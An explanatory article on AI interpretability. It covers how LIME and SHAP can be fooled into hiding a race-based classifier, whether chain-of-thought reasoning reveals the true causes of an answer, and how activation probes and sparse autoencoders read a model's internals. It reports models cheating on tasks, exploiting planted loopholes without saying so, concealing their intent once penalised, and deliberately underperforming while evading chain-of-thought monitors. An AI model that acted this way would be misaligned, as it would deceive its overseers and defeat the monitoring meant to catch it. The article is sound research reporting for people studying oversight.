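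Researchers have since questioned how much failing the check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. A picture of a single bird may be a poor test, since the bird is the obvious thing to highlight whatever the network does. Researchers still use the original check on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for its own maps. Passing it shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map may still misdescribe them.

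### Explanations that conceal bias

LIME and SHAP analyse a program through its outputs on altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that many of these inputs look nothing like real people, and built a program to exploit this. It used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, the same county as in Rudin's example, and classified real defendants by race alone. When a second component detected an artificial case generated by LIME or SHAP, the program switched to a harmless rule based on a made-up feature unrelated to race, much as Volkswagen's software changed its behaviour when it detected an emissions test.

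The deception worked on LIME for every defendant held back for testing. The made-up feature came first in each explanation, while the program still judged them all by race. SHAP was harder to fool. The attack removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless rule used two made-up features, and this time the program departed from the racist rule in about 9% of cases. Slack and colleagues got broadly similar results with data on German borrowers and on crime in American communities.

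An inspector who relied on LIME would have approved a program that used nothing but race. She could have caught it more simply by changing only the recorded race of real defendants and running the program again, as long as the altered records still looked real to the detector. *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt to repair the methods themselves.

The weakness this attack exploits exists even when the developer is honest. A program may behave strangely on a combination of income and debt that no applicant has ever had, and an explanation built from such cases will partly describe that behaviour.

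### Methods that disagree

If two methods explain the same decision differently, the user has to decide which to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy appear as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another.

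Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, to models trained on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the most important features. The methods agreed more on tables with a few columns, and tended to agree less on neural networks than on simpler models. On images, agreement depended on the size of the regions being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

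Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how small changes to the applicant's case would affect the model's output, and SHAP compares her with other applicants, so both could be correct. But people rarely interpret them that way. When Krishna and colleagues showed users pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses indicated that the user had picked one by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

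*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree more about their outputs. Users then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods may make the same mistake.

### Why a positive score may mean nothing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the most general result. It covers every method that meets two conditions. The method's scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and when a model just adds up the separate effects of its inputs, the method must score each input by its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

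Suppose a bank's program gives higher scores as income rises to $90,000 and lower ones above that, perhaps because its training data included few richer people. An applicant earning $100,000 may still score much better than the average applicant, so SHAP gives her income a large positive value. She would be wrong to conclude that a raise would help, because it would lower her score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any type of model flexible enough to fit such a rise and fall, including ordinary neural networks. For any SHAP value and any behaviour near the applicant's income, some model has both, because the SHAP value also depends on how the model scores very different applicants.

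They stated the consequence as a limit on tests. Suppose the applicant uses the SHAP value to decide whether a raise would help or hurt. Her chance of being right has one worst case among models where a raise would help and another among models where it would hurt. These two worst-case chances add up to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves with 0.5 for each.

Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight real datasets. They found that SHAP and integrated gradients were little better than guessing for determining which direction to move an input or whether the network was sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, LIME and plain gradients could do better, since they focus on the area around the case being explained. On images, every method was close to guessing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later argued that attribution to single inputs can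 fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and proposed scoring groups of inputs together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. This is less elegant than computing a Shapley value, but it answers the applicant's question of whether a raise would help. The bank can enter the same application with an income of $101,000, $102,000 and so on, and see whether the decision changes.

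### What counts as a good explanation now

Despite these failures, there is no agreed standard for judging explanations. At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for judging them in 160 publications. The seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), puts technical soundness before any study of users. By its criteria, an explanation should have fidelity, the report's word for faithfulness, and stability, which means that similar cases get similar explanations. One can test fidelity by masking the inputs that an explanation identifies as important and seeing whether the output changes. But masking can create cases unlike any real one, which is the same weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited.

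For audits, Stumpf and colleagues want explanations that are faithful and stable, cover as many cases as possible, and give the auditor a correct understanding of the system. They also list the auditor's self-reported trust, which is odd because an auditor who had examined the racist program with LIME might have reported high trust.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that researchers keep inventing methods without settling what the methods are for. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve and 11% included a study with users. More than half claimed to test faithfulness, but the tests measure different things, and a method can pass one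 and fail another. (The classifications are approximate. The researchers checked 25 by hand and agreed with 88% of them.)

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom about 71% had used feature attribution. People more often chose a method because it was easy to use (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). About 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. Yet about three-quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. This may reflect who answered the survey, and earlier research found that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Another possible reason is that an explanation can help an engineer find a bug without being right every time.

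Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for future papers. Each paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, name a real use, and try the method with the people who would use it. They give counterfactual explanations as an example of a well-defined goal. They also respond to the objection that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. Deep learning, they reply, had accuracy figures to show that it was improving, and explanation has no such measure.

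More drastically, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that experts verify and certify what AI systems produce, replacing after-the-fact explanations as users' grounds for trust. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging. Their alternative again relies on test results, which can miss rare failures and can mislead if a system recognises that it is being tested. It seems too early to give up on explanations for systems where they are easy to check directly.

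### Where the methods still serve well

Methods that explain a single output work best on small models whose inputs are meaningful facts in a table. If a credit model adds up weighted inputs, and the inputs are treated as independent, each input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average for that input. The explanation then leaves out almost nothing about the model. For a somewhat more complicated model, a bank can compute LIME weights or a counterfactual in seconds and confirm them by running altered applications through the model.

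These methods are also good at raising suspicion. When LIME highlighted the word "Posting", the researchers could check the explanation by counting how often the word appeared in each class. If an explanation that can be checked this way turns out to be faulty, it only wastes some of a developer's time. Treating an explanation that reveals no bias as proof of fairness is much riskier, because the explanation may have missed the bias.

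### Long answers from language models

Attribution methods need a single number to explain. Peter Flach noted at the Dagstuhl seminar that even a program that chooses among several categories usually gets separate Shapley values for each one. A language model's 400-token answer involves 400 choices, each of which depends on the tokens before it. One could explain the probability of a single word, such as the name of the recommended account, but by then the model has written most of a paragraph in favour of that account, and the attribution may simply identify that paragraph as the reason for the word.

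Exact Shapley values for 20 inputs require about a million scores, and a prompt may contain thousands of tokens, so any practical method has to sample or work with larger pieces of text. Deleting words at random also produces broken sentences that no user would send. The disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found on news articles came from a small network sorting short texts into four topics, and a long answer leaves much more room for disagreement.

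A narrow question avoids most of these difficulties. In the savings example, an inspector can delete the hidden line and ask again. This is a counterfactual test that treats the whole line as one input and the choice of account as the output. If the assistant recommends account B in 90 of 100 runs with the line and 20 of 100 without it, the line has a large effect. The test works on a long answer because the inspector records only which of the two accounts the assistant recommends.

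Even this test can find only influences that are in the input. Suppose the company had put no instruction in the prompt and had instead trained the model on thousands of conversations that praised B's bank. There would be no line to delete. An attribution method might give a high score to the bank's name or to B's opening rate, and that score could accurately reflect which words mattered, but the customer would still not learn that the company had trained the model to favour the bank.

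## Does a model's written reasoning show why it answered?

A reasoning model's chain of thought can contain information that no attribution score would provide. If the savings assistant writes, before recommending account B, that the company wants it to favour B's bank, the reader learns that the assistant has broken its contract and why. But if it writes only about interest rates, the reader can't tell whether the hidden line had no effect or determined the recommendation without being mentioned.

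A chain of thought is therefore good evidence of why a model answered only if the causes that matter usually appear in it. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by planting causes in prompts and checking how often they appear in the chain of thought.

### Working that a model has to write down

A language model can send the results of its upper layers back to its bottom layer only by writing a token and then receiving it as input. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 other researchers from rival companies, universities and institutes point out that this limits how long a series of dependent steps a model can complete before it writes something. For a longer series, it has to use the text as working memory, much as someone multiplying two six-digit numbers needs paper.

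An assistant calculating the cost of a 25-year mortgage with three interest rate changes will probably have to write down some of the intermediate steps. People can usually follow these steps because models learn to write from human text, but this isn't guaranteed. A model could in principle use words with meanings different from their usual ones.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to write from a habit of writing. Models often write more than a task requires, and this has exposed a good deal of misconduct. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that planned to cheat on programming tasks and wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning. The habit can disappear in the next model, but the need should last as long as models can do only a little computation between one token and the next.

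An assistant told to favour a sponsor needs almost no reasoning to do so, because the prompt already names the bank to pick. The model therefore has no need to write down the influence that a customer would most like to know about. Training doesn't usually require it to either. If the reward depends only on the answer, the model gets the same reward whether or not its chain of thought mentions what influenced that answer. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls reading the reasoning a useful layer of defence but "not a silver bullet", and says it is most effective against harms that require complex reasoning.

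### The hint test

A researcher can test whether a chain of thought omits causes of the model's answer by introducing one herself. She asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and she checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue's influence.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They used it on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which wrote out their reasoning only when asked. In one version, the prompt contained solved examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the user said which answer he thought was right. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, and only one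 mentioned the cue.

One question was whether a sentence about the soccer player Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a cue, the model correctly linked the phrase to the 18-yard box. When the cue pointed to "implausible", it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in soccer and probably came from American football or golf. A reader who knew little about soccer would have found this convincing.

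Those models had no special training in reasoning, and later models with that training did better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans gave models cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option D. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

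Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found lower rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the more worrying cues, such as an answer that the model appeared to have obtained without permission, the rates were 20% and 29%. Rates were also lower on harder questions. The chains of thought that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity is unlikely to explain the omissions.

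Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding a model for correct answers to hard problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning. The rate of acknowledgement rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. When the researchers trained models on six tasks with planted loopholes, the models learned to use the loopholes more than 99% of the time, but in five of the tasks they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

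DeepSeek R1 scored 59% in one study and 39% in the other. A hint test result therefore depends on the cues as well as the model, and it does not measure the percentage of a model's reasoning that is true.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that the cues in these experiments were too easy to use, since a model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR repeated the test with clues that a model could use only after some calculation, and the calculation then nearly always appeared in the reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Both results fit the distinction between need and habit. They offer the savings customer little reassurance, because a hidden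 line in favour of B is much more like the professor's remark than like a calculation. The user's name in Transluce's experiment was also more like the professor's remark, and the newest GPT and Claude models rarely mentioned it although it shifted their behaviour.

The test is also harder to score when a model's answers vary from run to run. The assistant in the earlier example recommended account B in 90 of 100 runs with the hidden line and 20 of 100 without it. The line therefore accounts for about 70 of the 90 recommendations, and the other 20 would probably have happened anyway. Nobody can tell which recommendations the line caused, so a tester should expect only that a faithful assistant will acknowledge the line in about 70 of the 90 runs. Chains of thought that mentioned it in all 90 would overstate its influence, though customers would be unlikely to object.

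### What a reader can tell from the text

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that inspectors rarely need a fully faithful account of a model's reasoning. They propose measuring "monitorability", which is whether a reader can correctly predict a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. A chain of thought could omit most of what went on inside the model and still reveal the cheating. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the model, because someone who knows no French would learn nothing from a perfectly faithful chain of thought written in French. The reader, or monitor, is normally another language model, since there is too much text for human staff to read.

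OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presented 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They use different methods to establish the right answers for grading the monitor. Some extend the hint test by changing something in the prompt and asking whether the monitor can find evidence that the change affected the model's behaviour. To prevent the monitor from guessing, the researchers tell it that the change was present even when it wasn't. Others use mathematics problems that can be solved in only a few ways, so a correct answer shows that the model used one of them. A third group relies on facts about the result. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code still passes every check, the model must have tampered with something.

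The researchers summarise a monitor's performance in one number:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is a monitor's true positive rate (the share of bad outputs it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of good outputs it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The hint tests use an adapted version of this score.

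Guan and colleagues chose this score because it does not change with how often a model misbehaves. Many common measures of accuracy would differ between two models that misbehave at different rates, even if the monitor detected misbehavior equally well in both. The score is therefore useful for comparing models, but it can mislead someone who has to act on the flags, because their value depends heavily on how rare misbehavior is.

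Suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad and 99,900 are good.

| True positive rate | True negative rate | Score | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of flagged outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 95 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 80 | 100 | 44% |

More than 98% of the first monitor's alarms are false, even though it scores 0.76. The second has the same score and raises about four times as many alarms. The third scores only slightly higher than the first, yet nearly half its alarms are real. Guan and colleagues note that their monitors often have a true negative rate close to 1, so they are closer to the third row. Still, anyone who relies on a monitor should ask for both rates as well as their product.

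A monitor that raises false alarms can still be useful. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can easily respond to a flag by having the model produce the output again or by passing the output to a slower check. For trust, it matters more how likely an unflagged output is to be bad. The first monitor passes 94,905 good outputs and 20 bad ones, so about one in 4,750 unflagged outputs is bad, compared with one in 1,000 of all outputs. This improvement lasts only as long as the monitor keeps catching 80% of the bad outputs.

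### What OpenAI's tests found

In December 2025, OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every test, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. Longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the others, but the only others tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, because the comparison required access to the full reasoning.

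One exception was Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is adapting its answer to please the user. Monitorability on this test was very low. This may be because agreeing with someone requires as little reasoning as favouring a sponsor. Agreeing to please users is also a common way for assistants to fail the people they advise.

OpenAI also compared models of different sizes. A large model can do more computation for each token it writes, so it may need to write less. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a large one that reasons briefly, and leaves more for a monitor to read. Running the smaller model this way costs more, which the researchers call a monitorability tax. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation in training.

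In another experiment, the researchers asked the model about its answer afterwards, as any user can. They asked, for example, whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. The monitor gained more from reading the new chain of thought that followed the question than from reading the model's reply alone. A customer who asks her assistant whether the company's instructions influenced its advice sees only the reply, which is the less informative part.

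OpenAI acknowledged that the tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that each covers only one aspect of reasoning. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code that computes the score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other developers can now run the same tests on their own models.

### How training could spoil the evidence

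Korbak and colleagues wrote that the chance to read models' reasoning is fragile. It might not survive much larger amounts of training on correct answers, since such training doesn't reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable. Developers might also reward reasoning for looking good. Even if they rewarded only answers, training those answers to please people might change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. Finally, a new design might let models do long calculations in their activations without needing text.

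There was already evidence for the second of these dangers. In its March 2025 study, OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. Most of the cheating continued, but the model no longer revealed its intention. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on chains of thought.

Developers may apply such pressure without meaning to. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training, and concluded that this had probably not made them much harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside organization, assessed that conclusion in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the accident would otherwise have caused him.

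For a time, models also seemed unable to shape their reasoning on purpose. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities gave 13 models instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models rarely managed it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, remarked on the mistake and then used it four more times. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. The Decoder gives the best result as 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives a maximum of about 15.4%. OpenAI wrote at the time that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor.

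### The fall with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The model's technical documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over “unchecked alien intelligence”*, calls the decrease substantial. It adds that even a monitor with access to everything, including the model's actions, did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol at most output lengths.

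OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by AISI, the British institute, in which Astra had to solve competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra's success rate fell to half on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. This bears on the argument from working memory, because a model that can do half an hour's worth of human mathematics without writing anything down needs to write for far fewer tasks.

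AISI also tested how well the models could control their written reasoning. Astra followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of samples, and Sol in 48%. The models had much less control over longer reasoning, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's own measurements allow a fairer comparison between generations. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1.7% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra's reasoning was also more compressed than that of either predecessor. AISI could generally understand it, but found more unclear phrases.

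AISI cautioned that some of the mathematics problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. The evaluators also had little time and could not complete tests in which the model acts as an agent. They measured abilities that could help a model escape monitoring and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

OpenAI tested that more directly by instructing models to misbehave without being caught. When it told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the affected answers. It caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance if Astra attempted it. If the first monitor in the table above caught 11 bad outputs in 100 instead of 80, the chance that an unflagged output was bad would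 be about one in 1,070, so an inspector who read the reasoning and found nothing would have learned almost nothing about whether the output was bad.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade detection, but Astra sometimes does so without being told. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor to Astra, without telling it to evade detection, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Mentioning the monitor made little difference on the multiple-choice questions. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better in several of the tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal its reasoning on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. So the original argument still seems to hold for those tasks, though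 fewer tasks now require written reasoning.

OpenAI maintains that Astra is nevertheless better behaved than Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. But if a monitor catches 80 of 100 bad acts by one model and 40 by the next, the second model may have committed half as many, or the monitor may have become half as good at detecting them. OpenAI's monitors check actions as well as reasoning, so worse detection is less likely to account for the whole difference. Still, the harder Astra is to monitor, the weaker the evidence that fewer flags reflect better behavior.

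OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* refers to system cards for GPT-6.2, so Astra is no longer the company's newest model. Monitorability has to be measured again for each model, because the encouraging results of December 2025 were out of date within nine months.

### Disputed causes

Korbak, who had by then joined OpenAI, wrote when Astra came out that the company attributed the fall to a jump in the model's intelligence. OpenAI did not believe that it had put direct pressure on the reasoning, or that a change in the model's design had caused the fall.

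On the day Astra was released, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that outside experts feared its design would make later agents harder to oversee. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI had made a change that lets models compute for longer before producing each token of reasoning. This would weaken the limit that the argument from working memory depends on, because a model that can take more steps between tokens has less need to write them down. OpenAI says Astra uses the technique only a little and that it has had a minimal effect.

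The disagreement matters because a developer can give up a design that hides reasoning, with some loss of performance. But if intelligence alone is responsible, every developer will lose this source of evidence as its models improve, whatever design it chooses. The March study complicates the explanation because it found that more training on problems with checkable answers greatly reduced models' control over their reasoning. Astra's control still rose, so something else must have outweighed that effect.

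Training otherwise identical models with and without the new design and comparing their scores could settle much of this, but only the developers can afford to do so at full scale. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish evidence of how monitorability varies with design and training method. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability, and that such a report becomes a filing to the European Union's AI Office under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company measures monitorability during training as well as before release, and studies what affects it. Measurements during training could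 at least show when a decline begins.

### A limit until something better exists

Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI was becoming less and less able to rely on reading chains of thought. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers respond by agreeing on limits that none of their models may cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought.

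The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average, over all the tokens in a test text, of

−ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these losses use natural logarithms, 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. At about 0.76, or 47%, an OpenAI model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, and current methods of checking models to become even less effective as they do.

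Perplexity is attractive as a limit because a developer can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. Pachocki himself objects that companies use different test texts, that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that the measure ignores chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. According to the newsletter thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

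Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for one of its own models on OpenAI's test set. It could do so only because OpenAI gave it permission and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that the proposal does not specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

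This is the more serious gap, because perplexity doesn't measure whether people can monitor a model. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they write down. The milestone would have to add a measure of this, and the monitorability score is an obvious starting point if it covers short, simple influences as well as elaborate plans. A successor would need to detect a preference for a sponsor even when the model had written nothing about it. The most direct place to look is the model's activations, because any such preference has to act through them.

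## What can be read from a model's internal activity?

An inspector with white-box access could in principle find a preference for a sponsor in the model's activations, even if the model never writes about it. In practice, the activations are a huge set of numbers without labels. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that researchers often use for this work, computes 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers for every token, or about 650 million for a 1,000-token conversation. The inspector needs a method to interpret them.

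### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one fact from the activations. Suppose the inspector wants to detect the hidden line that asks the savings assistant to favour account B. She records the activations at one layer in a few thousand conversations, half of them with the line, and finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The usual formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

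where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and p the estimated probability that the line is present. The term w·a means that she multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. With only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and p is about 0.82.

Probes take little compute and can be very accurate. In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Many of the requests included jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model comply when it should refuse. The probes were almost perfect, even on new datasets with jailbreaks that were not in their training data.

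But a probe can detect only what its maker has labelled examples of, and it may detect something that only correlates with the fact she cares about. If the prompts with the hidden line are all slightly longer than the others, the probe may be detecting length instead.

A probe can also mislead its user when it reads the activations correctly. An assistant has to read a hidden instruction before it can obey or ignore it, so the instruction will leave traces in the activations either way. Even a perfect probe for those traces would raise the same alarm whether the assistant followed the instruction or gave its advice on merit.

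### Changing an activation to test a cause

To find out whether the model uses the information, the inspector can change the activations and watch the output. One way is to remove everything that the probe responds to:

a′ = a − (w·a / w·w) × w

In the small example, w·a is 2.5 and w·w is 5, so the activations change from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0), and w·a′ is zero. She makes this change at every token while the assistant answers. If the assistant recommended account B in 90 of 100 runs before the change and in 25 of 100 after it, the information she removed was probably a cause. If it still recommends B in 90, either the line had no effect or it acted through activations that the probe doesn't cover.

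Information can be readable from a model's activations even when the model does not use it for the task at hand. In an experiment at Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and replaced the activation pattern that stood for the word "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable from the activations in both tasks, but only the first task depended on it.

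A typical error with interventions is to make a change so large that it puts the model into a state it would never reach by itself, much as LIME's altered inputs can describe people who don't exist. Careful experimenters therefore also make random changes of the same size, to check that the output depends on what they changed and not just on the model being disturbed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only build a probe for a motive they have already thought of. Sparse autoencoders were meant to help with this, because researchers can use them to look for a model's concepts without labels.

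A single activation rarely stands for one thing. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have activations per layer, so each concept is spread over many numbers and each number takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f says how strongly that pattern is present. There may be tens of thousands of patterns, but for any one token nearly all the f's should be zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the network to minimise

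(size of the error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. A person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's strength. Suppose the true strength is 1 and no other feature is present. The autoencoder then minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a version meant to reduce such biases.

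More worryingly, an autoencoder can miss the right features altogether. Nobody knows what the right features are in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

Smith and colleagues tested whether the features were useful anyway. They expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. But a classifier that used one feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 fitted them and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the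 gap. An ordinary probe also got worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

The DeepMind team decided to make this research a lower priority. Other researchers had similar experiences. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no consistent gain from adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes. The same researchers write in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that their early successes kept disappearing once they looked for a strong alternative to compare them with.

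Samuel Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, thought the DeepMind test was the wrong one. He argued that even with a perfect autoencoder, classifiers that used only a few features might not handle unfamiliar cases much better than ordinary probes. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not really as a test of autoencoders. He would rather test tasks in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier should ignore. A DeepMind researcher replied that the probing result was only part of the reason for the change of priorities, and that a really good tool should have had more successes by then.

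Marks is probably right that sorting requests is a poor test of a tool for understanding. But an inspector has to be able to trust what she reads, so the missing information is a problem for her whatever her task. The autoencoders helped the DeepMind team in one way, by exposing accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. LIME revealed a similar accident with the word "Posting", and simpler methods can often find such differences too.

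### Tracing a calculation

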